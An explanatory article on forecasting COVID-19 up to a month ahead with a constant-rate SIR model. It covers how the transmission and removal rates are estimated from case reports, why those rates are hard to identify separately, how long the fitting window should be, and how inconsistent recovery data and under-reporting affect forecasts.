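# Forecasting COVID-19 up to a month ahead with a constant-coefficient SIR model

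## What is a constant-coefficient SIR forecast?

The SIR model describes mathematically how an infectious disease spreads through a population. It divides people into the susceptible (S), who can still catch the disease; the infected (I), who can pass it on; and the removed (R), who have recovered or died. A transmission rate governs how fast susceptible people become infected, and a removal rate governs how fast infected people stop being infectious. Kermack and McKendrick (1927) derived the model in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* as a special case of a broader theory, in which a patient's infectivity and chance of recovery could change during the illness.

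Many research groups used the SIR model when COVID-19 spread in 2020. To make a constant-coefficient SIR forecast, or constant-rate forecast for short, a forecaster estimates the model's two rates from recent case data, holds them fixed, and uses the equations to calculate the course of the epidemic over the following days or weeks. In a real epidemic the rates change, because people change their habits, governments impose and lift restrictions, and the virus mutates. The practical question is how far ahead one can forecast before these changes make the results too inaccurate.

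### The equations

Let N be the size of the population, so that S + I + R = N. Hethcote (2000), in *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*, writes the model as three differential equations, each giving the daily change in one group:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per day. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. *Identification of a time-varying SIR Model for Covid-19* (Haselein and Eckhard, 2024) treats β as the product of the number of encounters a person has each day and the probability that an encounter passes on the disease. Only a share S/N of those encounters is with susceptible people, so one infectious person causes βS/N infections a day, and I infectious people cause βSI/N. Newly infected people move from the susceptible group to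 the infected group, so the term is subtracted in the equation for S and added in the equation for I.

Dividing by N implies that people in a large city have about as many risky contacts as people in a small town. Kermack and McKendrick's equations don't include this division. Hethcote prefers it for human diseases, citing data on five diseases in communities of 1,000 to 400,000 people that showed contact rates hardly depended on population size. For a single country with a fixed N, the two versions are equivalent.

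The other term, γI, is the number of people who stop being infectious each day. The removal rate γ is the share of infectious people who do so each day, and 1/γ is the mean infectious period in days. For COVID-19, Haselein and Eckhard use a mean infectious period of ten days, so γ = 0.1, while *Prospects and limits of SIR-type Mathematical Models to Capture the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) uses fourteen, so γ ≈ 0.07. Nelson (2021), in *Introductory models of COVID-19 in the United States*, points out that people leave the infectious group through isolation and quarantine as well as recovery, so 1/γ can be shorter than the illness.

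Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Once some people are immune, the relevant figure is the effective reproduction number, βS/(γN), which Hethcote calls the replacement number. The epidemic grows while it exceeds one and shrinks when it falls below one. The growth rate r carries the same information as a daily speed:

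r = βS/N − γ = γ × (effective reproduction number − 1)

Suppose β is 0.2, γ is 0.1 and 90% of the population is still susceptible. The effective reproduction number is then 1.8 and r is 0.08, so the number infected rises by about 8% a day.

### Why a short forecast is almost exponential

With this definition the second equation becomes dI/dt = rI. If r were constant, the solution would be I(t) = I(0)e^(rt), which is exponential growth when r is positive and exponential decline when it is negative. But r falls slowly as S falls, because each infectious person meets fewer people who can still catch the disease. Kermack and McKendrick ignore this effect for the early stages of an epidemic in a large population, when the share of people unaffected barely changes. Haselein and Eckhard make the same simplification by setting S ≈ N.

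For a forecaster, it does not matter whether 99% or 60% of people are susceptible on the day of the forecast, provided that the share changes little before the forecast ends. The table continues the example above in daily steps, for a population of one million with 5,000 people infected at the start, and compares the SIR result with plain growth of 8% a day.

| Day | Susceptible | Infected, SIR | Infected, plain 8% growth | SIR lower by |
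|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 7 | 892,010 | 8,530 | 8,570 | 0.4% |
| 14 | 878,600 | 14,380 | 14,690 | 2% |
| 28 | 822,140 | 37,720 | 43,140 | 13% |

After one week the two are practically indistinguishable. After four weeks they differ by 13%, but this is a severe outbreak, in which nearly 8% of the population catches the disease within the month. With 500 people infected at the start instead of 5,000, the gap at four weeks would be about 1.4%. New infections per day, βSI/N, are nearly proportional to I because S is almost constant.

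Nelson fitted an exponential curve to early American data, the daily reported cases in the 19 days after 26 February 2020, and found a growth rate of 0.26 per day, so cases doubled in under three days. The measured decline in the susceptible group later on depends on the country and on how many infections the authorities detect. Hossain and Alam (2026), in *Fractional-Order Hybrid SIR Forecasting of COVID-19 in Bangladesh and the United States*, reconstructed the three groups from reported cases between April 2020 and January 2022. The susceptible share stayed at or above 99% in Bangladesh but fell to about 83% in the United States. Both figures understate the true depletion because many infections went unreported, but the American decline was spread over 21 months, and little of it occurred in a typical fortnight.

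Over a few weeks, a constant-coefficient SIR forecast is mostly an exponential extrapolation with a slight downward bend. Its accuracy depends mainly on whether the forecaster starts with the right growth rate and whether that rate lasts.

### What the model assumes

The equations assume even mixing, meaning that every infectious person is equally likely to meet every susceptible person. *Prospects and limits of SIR-type Mathematical Models to Capture the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists this among the model's important assumptions. Nelson compares it to molecules bumping into each other in a solution, but notes that people are not molecules. Hethcote calls it unrealistic, since children have more contacts than adults and contact rates differ between regions and social groups. The assumption causes limited error in a short forecast, because a β estimated from recent national cases already averages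 over these differences. It causes more error when that average changes, for instance when an outbreak moves into a group with more contacts.

The model also assumes that infection confers lasting immunity. In early 2020, evidence had neither proved nor disproved this for COVID-19, as *A Modified SIR Model for the COVID-19 Contagion in Italy* (2020) noted. If immunity lasts many months, only a small fraction of recovered people become susceptible again during a four-week forecast, so the assumption is much safer there than in a year-long forecast.

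A third simplification is the closed population. *Dynamic tracking with model-based forecasting for the spread of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) states the usual version, in which N is constant and the model ignores births and deaths from other causes. Hethcote reserves this form of the model for outbreaks that last less than a year. Ignoring travel is a bigger problem for COVID-19, because a few infected arrivals can noticeably change the count where few people are infected.

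Hethcote shows that the term γI corresponds to exponentially distributed infectious periods, with a fraction e^(−γt) of patients still infectious t days after infection. If the mean is ten days, about 10% of patients stop being infectious within the first day, 37% are still infectious after ten days, and 5% after thirty. Real infectious periods vary less. The model also lets people infect others from the moment they catch the disease, whereas the related SEIR model adds a group of exposed people (E) who are infected but not yet infectious. Both assumptions affect the reproduction number that one infers from a given growth rate. They matter less for the short forecast itself, since models with a latent period or less variable infectious periods also settle into exponential growth when conditions are stable.

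The most harmful assumption is that β and γ do not change. *Modelling epidemics* (2021) describes it as an implicit assumption that people's behaviour is always constant and homogeneous. Haselein and Eckhard give three reasons why a single β fails over long periods: people change their behaviour as the disease spreads, authorities introduce containment measures, and the pathogen can become more or less contagious. The constant-rate forecast assumes only that these changes will be small between the last day of data and the day being forecast.

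### Making the forecast and repeating it

The forecaster first picks a forecast origin, the last day whose data the forecast may use. The forecaster then estimates β, and often γ, from the fitting window, the recent stretch of data leading up to the origin. Many studies instead take γ from clinical knowledge of the infectious period. Starting from the values of S, I and R at the origin, a computer runs the equations forward in steps of a day or less. In a one-day step, it calculates the new infections, moves them from S to I, and moves γI people from I to R. The horizon is the number of days between the origin and the day being forecast. When new data arrive, the forecaster moves the origin forward, re-estimates the rates and issues a new forecast.

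Hossain and Alam's study gives a clear example. It mainly concerns a more elaborate model in which the past has a lasting influence, and uses the ordinary constant-rate SIR model for comparison. They forecast from 27 weekly origins, running from 15 April to 14 October 2021. For each forecast, they smoothed the reported cases with an average over the preceding seven days, calculated β for each day, and held it at the mean of its last seven values. They kept γ at 1/14 in their main comparison with other methods and ran the equations 7 and 14 days ahead. An average centred on each day would have included reports from after the origin in the forecast.

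Haselein and Eckhard used a denser schedule on 770 days of data from the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. Starting on day 100 of the epidemic, they held β constant and compared the model's forecasts with the recorded data 7, 14, 30, 60 and 180 days later. They then repeated the process from day 101, and so on.

Refitting the model makes the constant rates tolerable. Each forecast holds β fixed, but estimating it again each week can keep the forecasts in line with a changing epidemic. In *Real-Time Differential Epidemic Analysis and Prediction for COVID-19 Pandemic*, Tan and Chen (2020) compared epidemic forecasting to weather forecasting, where only short-term predictions are usually accurate. They fitted an SEIR model to a short window of recent data and proposed it for projections of about a month.

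### Fitting one pair of rates to a whole epidemic

Much of the SIR work on COVID-19 was more ambitious and tried to project the whole epidemic, including its peak and end, from a single pair of rates. *Analysis of the COVID-19 pandemic by SIR model and machine learning technics* (Ndiaye, Tendeng and Seck, 2020) did this for Senegal in April 2020. It set β at 0.25 and γ at 1/30 in a model population of 10,000, and the resulting curve peaked around day 40 with 60% of the population infected at once. Such a result requires the rates to stay constant through weeks in which any society would react to the epidemic.

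Other studies estimated the rates from data but still used them to predict when an outbreak would end. Amiri Mehra, Shafieirad and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Estimation and Prediction of COVID-19 Epidemic Turning Point and Ending Time*, fitted the SIR curves to South Korean data and used the resulting model to predict the turning point and end of the outbreak in the United States. *An Overview of the World Current and Future Assessment of Novel COVID-19* fitted a separate curve for each of several countries and gave dates for the end of the pandemic there.

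Fits of this kind become reliable only late in a wave. *Monitoring and Forecasting COVID-19* (de Andres, de Andres-Bragado and Hoessly, 2021) tested how much of a wave's data a minimal SIR model needs before its predictions come within about 2%. By its estimate, the model needs data until roughly a week after the second inflexion point in daily cases, where the decline after the peak begins to slow. By then most of the wave is over. *Inefficiency of SIR models in forecasting COVID-19 epidemic* (Moein, Nickaeen and colleagues, 2021) found that the model could not accurately forecast the epidemic in the Iranian province of Isfahan in the long term. That is strong evidence against predicting a whole epidemic this way, but it doesn't show how well the same equations forecast a week or two ahead with freshly estimated rates.

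A good fit to a finished epidemic is also weak evidence for the model. Kermack and McKendrick found that their constant-rate curve roughly matched weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905–06, but they warned against drawing conclusions about the actual rates. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* describes a later objection by Bacaër, that the deaths spilled over from a seasonal cycle of plague in rats and mice dating back to at least 1897. The rise and fall in deaths could therefore have been caused by the seasons rather than by a shrinking supply of susceptible hosts, as the model assumes.

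### Measuring the error

A fairer test compares each forecast with data that the forecaster had not yet seen. The usual summary is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. For n forecasts it is

MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |forecast − observed| / observed

If two forecasts are 120 and 80 cases and the true number is 100 both times, their MAPE is 20%. Without the absolute value, the errors would average to zero, so a signed average is a poor measure of the typical error's size. MAPE is undefined when the observed number is zero. It also penalizes overestimates more heavily, because a forecast of cases can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount.

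Whether a MAPE of 20% is good depends on how hard the period was to forecast, so a forecast should be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the persistence forecast, in which cases continue at their latest level. For weekly totals, it repeats the total of the past seven days. In SIR terms, persistence means a growth rate of zero, or an effective reproduction number of one. With r = 0.08, a constant-rate forecast for seven days ahead is about 1.7 times the persistence forecast, and at 28 days it is more than seven times as high in the example above. The constant-rate forecast is much more accurate if growth continues, but if growth stops soon after the forecast origin, persistence is nearly right and the SIR forecast is far too high.

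## How are the two rates estimated from recent case data?

Health authorities' daily reports mainly count new positive tests. Some authorities also count recoveries and deaths, but the records have gaps. For example, Ahmetolan, Bilge and colleagues (2020) noted in *What Can We Estimate from Fatality and Infectious Case Data* that Spain stopped sharing data on discharged patients in May 2020. A forecaster therefore has to reconstruct S, I and R from the reports before calculating β and γ.

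### From daily reports to S, I and R

Raw daily counts are uneven, partly because offices report less at weekends and catch up afterwards. Rubio-Herrero and Wang (2021), in *A Flexible Rolling Regression Framework for Time-Varying SIRD models*, observed that databases usually recorded the weekend's changes on Mondays. A seven-day average removes most of this pattern because any seven consecutive days include each day of the week once. Rubio-Herrero and Wang used a five-day average for their Minnesota data, which works less well because five consecutive days can include two weekend days, one or none.

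Let C_t be the smoothed number of new cases on day t. The forecaster subtracts these cases from S, adds them to I, and moves a share γ of the previous day's infected people to R:

S_t = S_(t−1) − C_t

I_t = I_(t−1) + C_t − γI_(t−1)

R_t = R_(t−1) + γI_(t−1)

In the model, new infections equal βSI/N. Setting this equal to the reported new cases and solving for β gives an estimate for each day:

β_t = N × C_t / (S_(t−1) × I_(t−1))

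The recursion needs a starting value for I, which is usually a guess. Applying the second equation repeatedly shows why the guess soon stops mattering:

I_t = C_t + (1 − γ)C_(t−1) + (1 − γ)²C_(t−2) + …

The number of people currently infected, I, is a weighted sum of past cases. If γ is 0.1, a case reported ten days ago counts as 0.35 of an infectious person today. An error in the starting value of I shrinks at the same pace, so 4% of it remains after 30 days. If authorities detect a constant share of infections, C and I are too low by the same factor, and the error in β comes only from the error in S.

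### A worked example

Take a country of 10 million people, of whom 9.5 million are susceptible and 20,000 are infected. In one day there are 2,850 new infections, and 2,000 people stop being infectious. Then

β = 10,000,000 × 2,850 / (9,500,000 × 20,000) = 0.15

γ = 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.10

r = 0.15 × 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.0425

The number infected rises by 850 to 20,850, which is 4.25% in a day, and the effective reproduction number is 1.425.

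A single day's estimate of r is sensitive to reporting errors because r is a small difference between two larger numbers. If an error raised the day's new cases by 10%, to 3,135, β would also rise by 10%, to 0.165, but r would rise by a third, from 0.0425 to 0.0568. Forecasters therefore average the daily estimates over a fitting window.

Susyanto and Arcede (2024), in *Unveiling SIR Model Parameters*, used a version of this method that also estimates γ from the data. For each date, they measured the change in S and in R from the day before to the day after, and halved it to get a daily rate. They divided the rate for S by SI/N to get β, and the rate for R by I to get γ. They averaged these daily values over the last 14 days and forecast the next seven. Each daily value needs the following day's data, so the newest one is for the day before the forecast origin.

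In a test on 60 days of simulated data with β = 0.25 and γ = 0.1, the method recovered 0.2503 and 0.1002. The simulated data contained no noise, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the method works on real reports. The 95% interval is the average of the daily values plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. It describes the spread of the daily values, which is wider than the uncertainty in their average if the daily errors are independent.

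### Fitting the whole window by least squares

The main alternative is to fit the model's entire trajectory over the window. A computer starts with trial values of β and γ, runs the SIR equations from the first day of the window, and adds up the squared differences between the model's daily new cases and the reported ones. It then adjusts the rates, and often the number infected on the first day, until the sum stops falling.

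The daily method starts each day from the reconstructed S and I. A trajectory fit instead runs the model from the start of the window without resetting it to the data, as the forecast does. Slightly wrong rates make the model's output drift away from the data and produce a large error, so the fit penalizes mistakes that build up over several days.

Minimizing errors several days ahead has the disadvantage of being harder to compute. According to *A Modified SIR Model for the COVID-19 Contagion in Italy*, the problem is usually non-convex, so a computer can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. That study instead fitted the daily changes in infections, recoveries and deaths. Once the unknown detection rate and the initial number of susceptible people are fixed, this is a linear regression with a single best answer. The regression gave recent days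 more weight, so a squared error from a week before the end of the data counted for about 23% as much as one from the last day.

Linear regression is closely related to averaging the daily estimates. Write x_t for S_(t−1)I_(t−1)/N, so that the model's new cases are βx_t. The least-squares value of β is then

β = Σ x_t C_t / Σ x_t² = Σ x_t² β_t / Σ x_t²

This is an average of the daily β values, weighted towards days with more infected people. Forecasters want the most recent days to have the most weight, which happens in a growing epidemic, but in a declining one the oldest days have the most. Trajectory fits to raw counts are similarly biased towards days with high counts, and fitting the logarithms of the counts reduces this bias.

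A trajectory fit can also end above or below the latest data. If the fitted curve is 10% too low at the origin, a forecast that continues it starts 10% too low. The forecaster can avoid this by keeping the fitted rates but starting the forecast from the reconstructed S, I and R at the origin.

### Why case counts determine β − γ but not each rate

Both methods have trouble separating β from γ. Suppose cases have grown by a constant proportion r each day for some time. The weighted sum for I then simplifies to

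I_(t−1) = C_t / (r + γ)

A forecaster who assumes a larger γ calculates a smaller I, because people leave the infected group sooner. Dividing the same new cases by a smaller I gives a larger β. Substituting this I into the formula for β gives

βS/N = r + γ

The forecaster therefore recovers the same growth rate whatever value of γ they assume. Early in an epidemic, when S/N is close to one, the case data determine β − γ. The table applies three values of γ to the worked example, in which there are 2,850 new cases a day, growing at 4.25%.

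| Assumed γ | Infectious period | Infected | β | Growth rate r | Effective reproduction number | Susceptible share at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 days | 11,750 | 0.255 | 0.0425 | 1.21 | 78% |
| 0.10 | 10 days | 20,000 | 0.150 | 0.0425 | 1.43 | 67% |
| 0.071 | 14 days | 25,020 | 0.120 | 0.0425 | 1.60 | 60% |

The three versions' forecasts of new cases one week ahead differ by only about 0.1%, because they share the same growth rate and few people catch the disease in a week. But their reproduction numbers and peaks are quite different. The number infected stops growing when the susceptible share falls to γ/β. If that share starts at 95%, another 1.7 million people would have to catch the disease before the peak in the first version, and 3.5 million in the last.

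Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem with simulated data in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*. They ran an SIR epidemic in a population of 10 million with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, added random noise to the daily infections up to about the peak on day 120, and fitted both rates. In 1,000 repetitions, the estimates lay close to a line along which β and γ rose by equal amounts. The true basic reproduction number was 3, but its estimates ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The noise was large, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases a day, and less noise would narrow the range. But the fitting was also easier than in any real forecast, because the model was exactly right, the rates never changed, and the starting values were known.

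They also derived an approximate formula for how far apart two such epidemics are before the peak. If both rates are higher by the same amount d, the share of people still susceptible after t days differs by about

d × i₀ × (e^((β−γ)t) − 1) / (β − γ)

where i₀ is the share infected at the start. In their example, raising the rates to 0.24 and 0.10 gives a difference of roughly 950 people in 10 million after 60 days, when about 6,700 have caught the disease. That is a gap of 14%, but it is nearly the same 14% on every day of the early epidemic. A slightly larger number of infected people at the start, or a slightly higher detection rate, would have the same effect. A forecaster who doesn't know these quantities precisely can't tell the two pairs of rates apart.

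### Does a longer record separate the rates?

In principle, case data can determine β and γ separately, because the way growth slows as the susceptible group shrinks depends on each of them. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, proved that with perfect data, the growth rate at the start of a wave and the rate of decline at its end are enough to determine both the basic reproduction number and the infectious period.

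Real data gave much less satisfactory results, even for a whole wave. When the SIR model was fitted by least squares to 84 days of Omicron cases in New York City, from November 2021 to February 2022, mean infectious periods of 2.9 and 25.6 days produced almost identical curves, with errors of 6.4% and 5.9%. The corresponding basic reproduction numbers were about 1.5 and 5.5. Only the initial growth rate was stable across the two fits, at 0.174 and 0.175 per day. Choosing the pair of rates with the smallest error does not solve the problem, because the better fit had the less plausible infectious period.

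They also tried their theoretical method, reading the initial growth and final decline directly from the data. It gave a basic reproduction number of 3.5 for New York and 8.1 for London, for the same variant in the same winter. The two cities may have differed somewhat in contacts and immunity, but it is hard to believe they differed enough to explain that gap. The final decline depends on testing and behaviour as well as on the infectious period, and it comes too late for a forecaster to use.

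Ahmetolan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the first wave. They ran the SIR model with a wide range of reproduction numbers and infectious periods for ten countries, using data up to 18 April 2020, and kept every combination that matched a country's cumulative cases to within 5%. In every country the acceptable combinations lay along a curve instead of clustering around one point. Only China and South Korea, where the first wave was over, had a clear best value. For China it was a reproduction number of 3 and an infectious period of about nine days, although the paper's conclusion gives five days. For South Korea it was 8 and 25 days, which the authors considered unreasonable.

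The type of data also affects the estimates. Prodanov (2020), in *Analytical Parameter Estimation of the SIR Epidemic Model*, fitted entire curves for several European countries, covering January to June 2020. Belgium's estimated basic reproduction number was 1.35 from deaths and 1.82 from cases, though both series describe the same epidemic.

Ahmetolan and colleagues found that they could estimate the date of the peak quite precisely even where they could not estimate the rates. For Germany and Iran, their estimate matched the recorded day exactly. But none of their estimated peaks was more than four days after the end of the data, and several were before it, so they were mostly recognizing a peak that had arrived or was about to arrive. That is much easier than predicting one a month away. Even so, their estimate was eight days too early for Italy and twelve for Spain. For the United States,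 they expected a peak within four days, but it had still not come by 1 July.

*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) supports this reading. It found that by the time an outbreak peaks, the data make the true values of the initial growth rate and the peak's height and date over 20 times more probable, on average, than they were beforehand. By then, estimates of the height and date are of little use to a forecaster.

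### Different answers from the same cases

When several sets of parameters fit the data equally well, statisticians call the parameters nonidentifiable. In *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, Roda, Varughese and colleagues (2020) argued that this was the main reason published predictions for Wuhan and other parts of China varied widely. Research groups could fit the same confirmed cases and still make different predictions. *From apparent to true*, which summarizes the study, gives the transmission rate and the ratio of confirmed cases to infections as examples of parameters that can offset each other.

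Roda and colleagues also compared the SIR model with the SEIR model, which adds the exposed group. They used the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The SIR model scored much better. An extra group adds a rate that the forecaster must estimate from the same series of cases, so it can make the ambiguity worse.

*From apparent to true* fits its models with Bayesian inference, which combines the data with prior assumptions and produces a range of plausible parameter values. Bayesian inference can show how wide the range of plausible rates is, and outside knowledge about the infectious period can narrow it, but no fitting method can extract information that the case counts don't contain. The paper's claim that this approach overcomes nonidentifiability is therefore too strong.

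Li points out in *Nonidentifiability in Parameter Estimation of Simple and Complex Epidemic Models* that equally good fits can imply very different values for quantities nobody observes, such as hidden or total infections. The choice among these fits matters less for forecasting next week's reported cases, because all of them continue the fitted series of reported cases in nearly the same way.

### Fixing the removal rate

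Case data alone can't determine both rates, so many forecasters take γ from clinical knowledge and estimate only β. This gives steadier results because random errors can no longer push β and γ up or down together.

Estimates of γ from recorded recoveries can be badly wrong. Using Italian data up to 30 March 2020, *A Modified SIR Model for the COVID-19 Contagion in Italy* obtained a recovery rate of 0.0005 per day for Marche, which taken literally means an average recovery time of more than five years. This is probably because authorities had registered very few recoveries by then. For Minnesota between April and December 2020, Rubio-Herrero and Wang found recovery rates between 0.011 and 0.083 per day, equivalent to average recovery times of 93 and 12 days. They attributed the general rise in the rate to better treatment and less crowded hospitals, but changes in record-keeping could also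 produce such a wide range.

If the assumed γ is somewhat wrong, the fitted β shifts to offset the error and the growth rate stays right, as in the table above. That β still works for forecasting, but it isn't a reliable measure of how contagious the disease is.

This compensation only works fully while growth is steady. Suppose transmission in the worked example halves overnight, so new cases drop to half of what the old trend implied. Dividing by the three values of I now gives different growth rates: −7.9% a day with γ = 0.20, −2.9% with γ = 0.10, and −1.4% with γ = 0.071. New cases would then fall by 44%, 18% or 10% over the next week. In practice, delays between infection and testing spread the drop over many days, so the results differ less. A clinically sensible γ is still most valuable just after transmission has changed.

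### How long should the fitting window be?

A short window makes the estimates noisy, and a long one includes days when the rates were different. If each daily estimate of β has an independent random error of 10%, averaging n days reduces this error to 10%/√n. But the average describes the middle of the window, (n − 1)/2 days before its end, so it is out of date if β has been drifting. The last two columns combine both errors as a root mean square.

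| Window | Random error | Total error if β drifts 1% a day | Total error if β drifts 0.2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 days | 3.8% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| 14 days | 2.7% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 28 days | 1.9% | 13.6% | 3.3% |

With fast drift, one week is the best of these windows and four weeks is by far the worst. With slow drift, two weeks is best, though the differences beyond one week are small. A window of one or two weeks is a reasonable default, but no single length suits every phase of an epidemic. Real reporting errors also last for several days at a time, which makes very short windows worse than they appear in the table. Shayak and colleagues, for example, left out a full fortnight when fitting the London data, which dipped around Christmas, apparently because of reporting problems.

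Rubio-Herrero and Wang used an algorithm to select a window of between 5 and 30 days for Minnesota. When the algorithm minimized only the error in reproducing the daily changes, it selected the minimum of five days, and the estimated rates were very noisy. With a moderate penalty for abrupt changes in the rates it selected 14 days, and with a heavy penalty 29. The longer windows gave smoother rates but shifted the timing of their rises and falls. The algorithm measured each window's error on data already used in the fit, which favours short windows. A forecaster should instead compare windows by their errors on later days.

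Fitting one rate to too long a period can make the model less accurate, as data from South Africa illustrate. *Bayesian inference of COVID-19 spreading rates in South Africa* compared six models of the confirmed cases up to 20 April 2020 by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts each observation from the others. The SIR model with a single transmission rate had the highest error score, 518. Letting the rate change twice reduced the score to 448, the lowest of the six.

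### The delay from smoothing

Smoothing also makes the estimates lag, because an average over today and the preceding six days is centred three days ago. If cases are growing by 4.25% a day, the average is about 11% below today's underlying level. This doesn't distort β during steady growth, because C and I are too low by the same proportion. But it affects the forecast level, so a forecaster who starts from smoothed cases should compare the result with later smoothed cases.

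A centred average avoids this delay by including the three days on each side of each date. Shayak and colleagues could use one because they were studying a finished wave, but a forecaster doesn't yet have the reports it needs from after the forecast origin.

Each round of smoothing adds a delay. If a forecaster takes seven-day averages of reported cases and then sets β to the mean of its last seven daily values, the result describes conditions about six days before the forecast origin. The infections it reflects happened even earlier, because people test positive some days after infection. If transmission fell sharply four days ago, most of the information in the estimate predates the fall.

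One way to save three days is to average only once. The forecaster reconstructs S and I from the raw reports and divides totals over the last seven days:

β = N × ΣC_t / Σ(S_(t−1) × I_(t−1))

The total in the numerator includes each day of the week once, so most of the weekly pattern cancels even if the reports aren't smoothed first. The pattern that remains in I is weak because I is a sum of cases from many days.

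## Which of the three counts can be forecast and checked?

A fitted SIR model forecasts S, I and R, but health authorities don't observe any of these directly. They record confirmed cases, deaths and sometimes recoveries. *Time-dependent and time-independent SIR models applied to the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) uses the usual conversion, in which I is confirmed cases minus recoveries and deaths, R is recoveries plus deaths, and S is the rest of the population. Forecasts can only be checked against the recorded counts, which vary widely in quality.

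### Susceptible people

In a country of 50 million people with 1,000,000 confirmed cases and 5,000 new ones a day, the recorded S is 49 million and falls by 35,000 in a week. A forecast of no new cases would overestimate S by only 0.07% after one week and 0.3% after four.

In Hossain and Alam's Bangladeshi data, forecasting S as the total population every day for 21 months would never have given an error of more than 1%. The equations require S, but a small error in forecasting it doesn't show that a forecast is good.

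### Infected people

The recorded I depends on how long the authorities count a case as active. When new cases are steady, I equals the daily number of new cases times the average number of days a case stays active. *Estimating Active Cases of COVID-19* (Álvarez, Baquero and colleagues, 2021) assumed ten days, based on a survey in which patients typically felt ill for three days before their test and recovered seven days after it. According to The Texas Tribune, Texas counted surviving patients as recovered after 14 days, or after 32 days for the 20% it assumed had needed hospital care, which averages 17.6 days. Michigan waited until 30 days after the onset of illness. With 5,000 new cases a day, these rules give roughly 50,000, 88,000 and 150,000 active cases.

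A long rule also delays the peak in active cases. Under a 30-day rule, the active count rises as long as today's new cases exceed those of 30 days ago, so it can keep rising for weeks after new cases start to fall.

In countries that recorded no recoveries, I was close to the cumulative number of cases. Devex's *What you need to know about 'active' and 'recovered' COVID-19 cases* reports that on 21 December 2020 the Johns Hopkins University database listed 99% of Serbia's confirmed cases as active, along with 97% of Belgium's and 96% of Britain's. A University of Virginia model that assumed typical recovery times estimated that 65% of the Serbian cases and 89% of the Belgian ones had recovered. Álvarez and colleagues found that the Johns Hopkins active count for Greece rose in early 2021 while new cases were falling.

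American data had the same problem. *Monitoring the pandemic* (2021) checked the data by subtracting today's total recoveries and deaths from the confirmed total at an earlier date. If every case lasted 15 days, the result would be zero for the total 15 days ago and negative for earlier dates. In the American data, the result was still mostly positive for the total 45 days ago, so many recoveries were probably missing. *Correction in Active Cases Data of COVID-19 for the US States* fitted a more detailed model to a different database and obtained a recovery rate of 0.015 per day, which implies an average illness of 67 days.

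What the active count measures can also change over time. In worldwide data, *Studying the course of Covid-19 by a recursive delay approach* (2021) found that cases stayed active for an average of 15 to 20 days until late March 2020, but for 30 to 40 days afterward. A removal rate estimated from the first period would have been far too high for the second, even if patients recovered equally fast in both.

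### Removed people

R changed suddenly in Bangladesh in May 2020. For 2 May, IEDCR's *Covid-19 Status Bangladesh* (2020), a bulletin from the national epidemiology institute, lists 8,790 cases, 177 recoveries and 175 deaths. For the next day, The Business Standard's *Recovery rate from Covid-19 jumps to 11% within a day* gives 9,455 cases, 1,063 recoveries and 177 deaths. Patients had previously needed two negative tests to count as recovered. Under a new guideline, they only had to be free of fever, cough and breathing problems. The new count would also include people who had recovered at home, according to The Daily Star's *Explaining the jump in number of Covid-19 recovered patients in Bangladesh*.

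With these figures, the infected count, I, fell from 8,438 to 8,215 on a day when the country reported a record 665 new cases. The removal rate calculated from the daily change in R jumped from 0.001 to 0.105. A forecaster who kept the rate at 0.001 would have predicted an R of about 361 for 3 May, but the recorded figure was 1,240.

The rules changed again on 28 June. The health directorate began to estimate recoveries without a final test, assuming that patients had recovered if they had no symptoms and needed no medicine in the last three days of isolation (*Bangladesh COVID-19 recovery rate rises in the absence of second test*). The recovered share of all cases soon rose from 40% to 54%, although some of that increase would have happened anyway. In *A Computational Modeling Study of COVID-19 in Bangladesh*, Khan, Haque and colleagues (2020) fitted their SIR model to confirmed cases alone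 because the guidelines on recovery had changed midway.

Recovery counts are also unreliable for comparing countries. According to *To lockdown or not to lockdown*, Spain had recorded almost twice as many recoveries as Italy by 17 April 2020, although Italy's outbreak had started earlier and the two countries' death figures were similar. Schaback (2020) pointed out in *Modelling Recovered Cases and Death Probabilities for the COVID-19 Outbreak* that Germany had no register of recoveries at all. Schaback first tried estimating recoveries by subtracting all deaths so far from the confirmed case count of two weeks earlier. For Italy on 14 March 2020, this gave 888 − 1,266 = −378 recovered people, because many of the dead had tested positive within the last two weeks. Johns Hopkins University eventually stopped publishing recovered and active counts, as it announced in *Recovery data to be discountinued*.

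A forecaster can avoid these breaks by fixing γ and reconstructing I and R from reported cases. But the reconstructed counts are sums of past case reports, so they provide no independent check on the forecast. Reported new cases are the best target for an SIR forecast.

### Under-reporting

Reported cases are only some of the infections. Suppose the authorities detect a constant share p. Multiplying the model's new infections by p gives

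p × βSI/N = β × (pS)(pI) / (pN)

Reported cases therefore follow the same equations with the same β, but in a population of pN instead of N. *A Modified SIR Model for the COVID-19 Contagion in Italy* uses this rescaling. A forecaster who ignores under-reporting gets S/N too high and β too low, but the errors cancel in βS/N, so the growth rate at the start of the forecast is right.

The forecast goes wrong only as S declines. Suppose the authorities in the example above detect one infection in ten, cases are steady and γ is 0.1. Then 10 million people have caught the disease, and 80% of the population is susceptible, not the recorded 98%. The forecaster also underestimates how fast S is falling, because only 5,000 of the 50,000 daily infections are reported. The forecast of daily reported cases is about 1% too high after one week and 8% too high after four. With less immunity or fewer infections,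 the error would be smaller.

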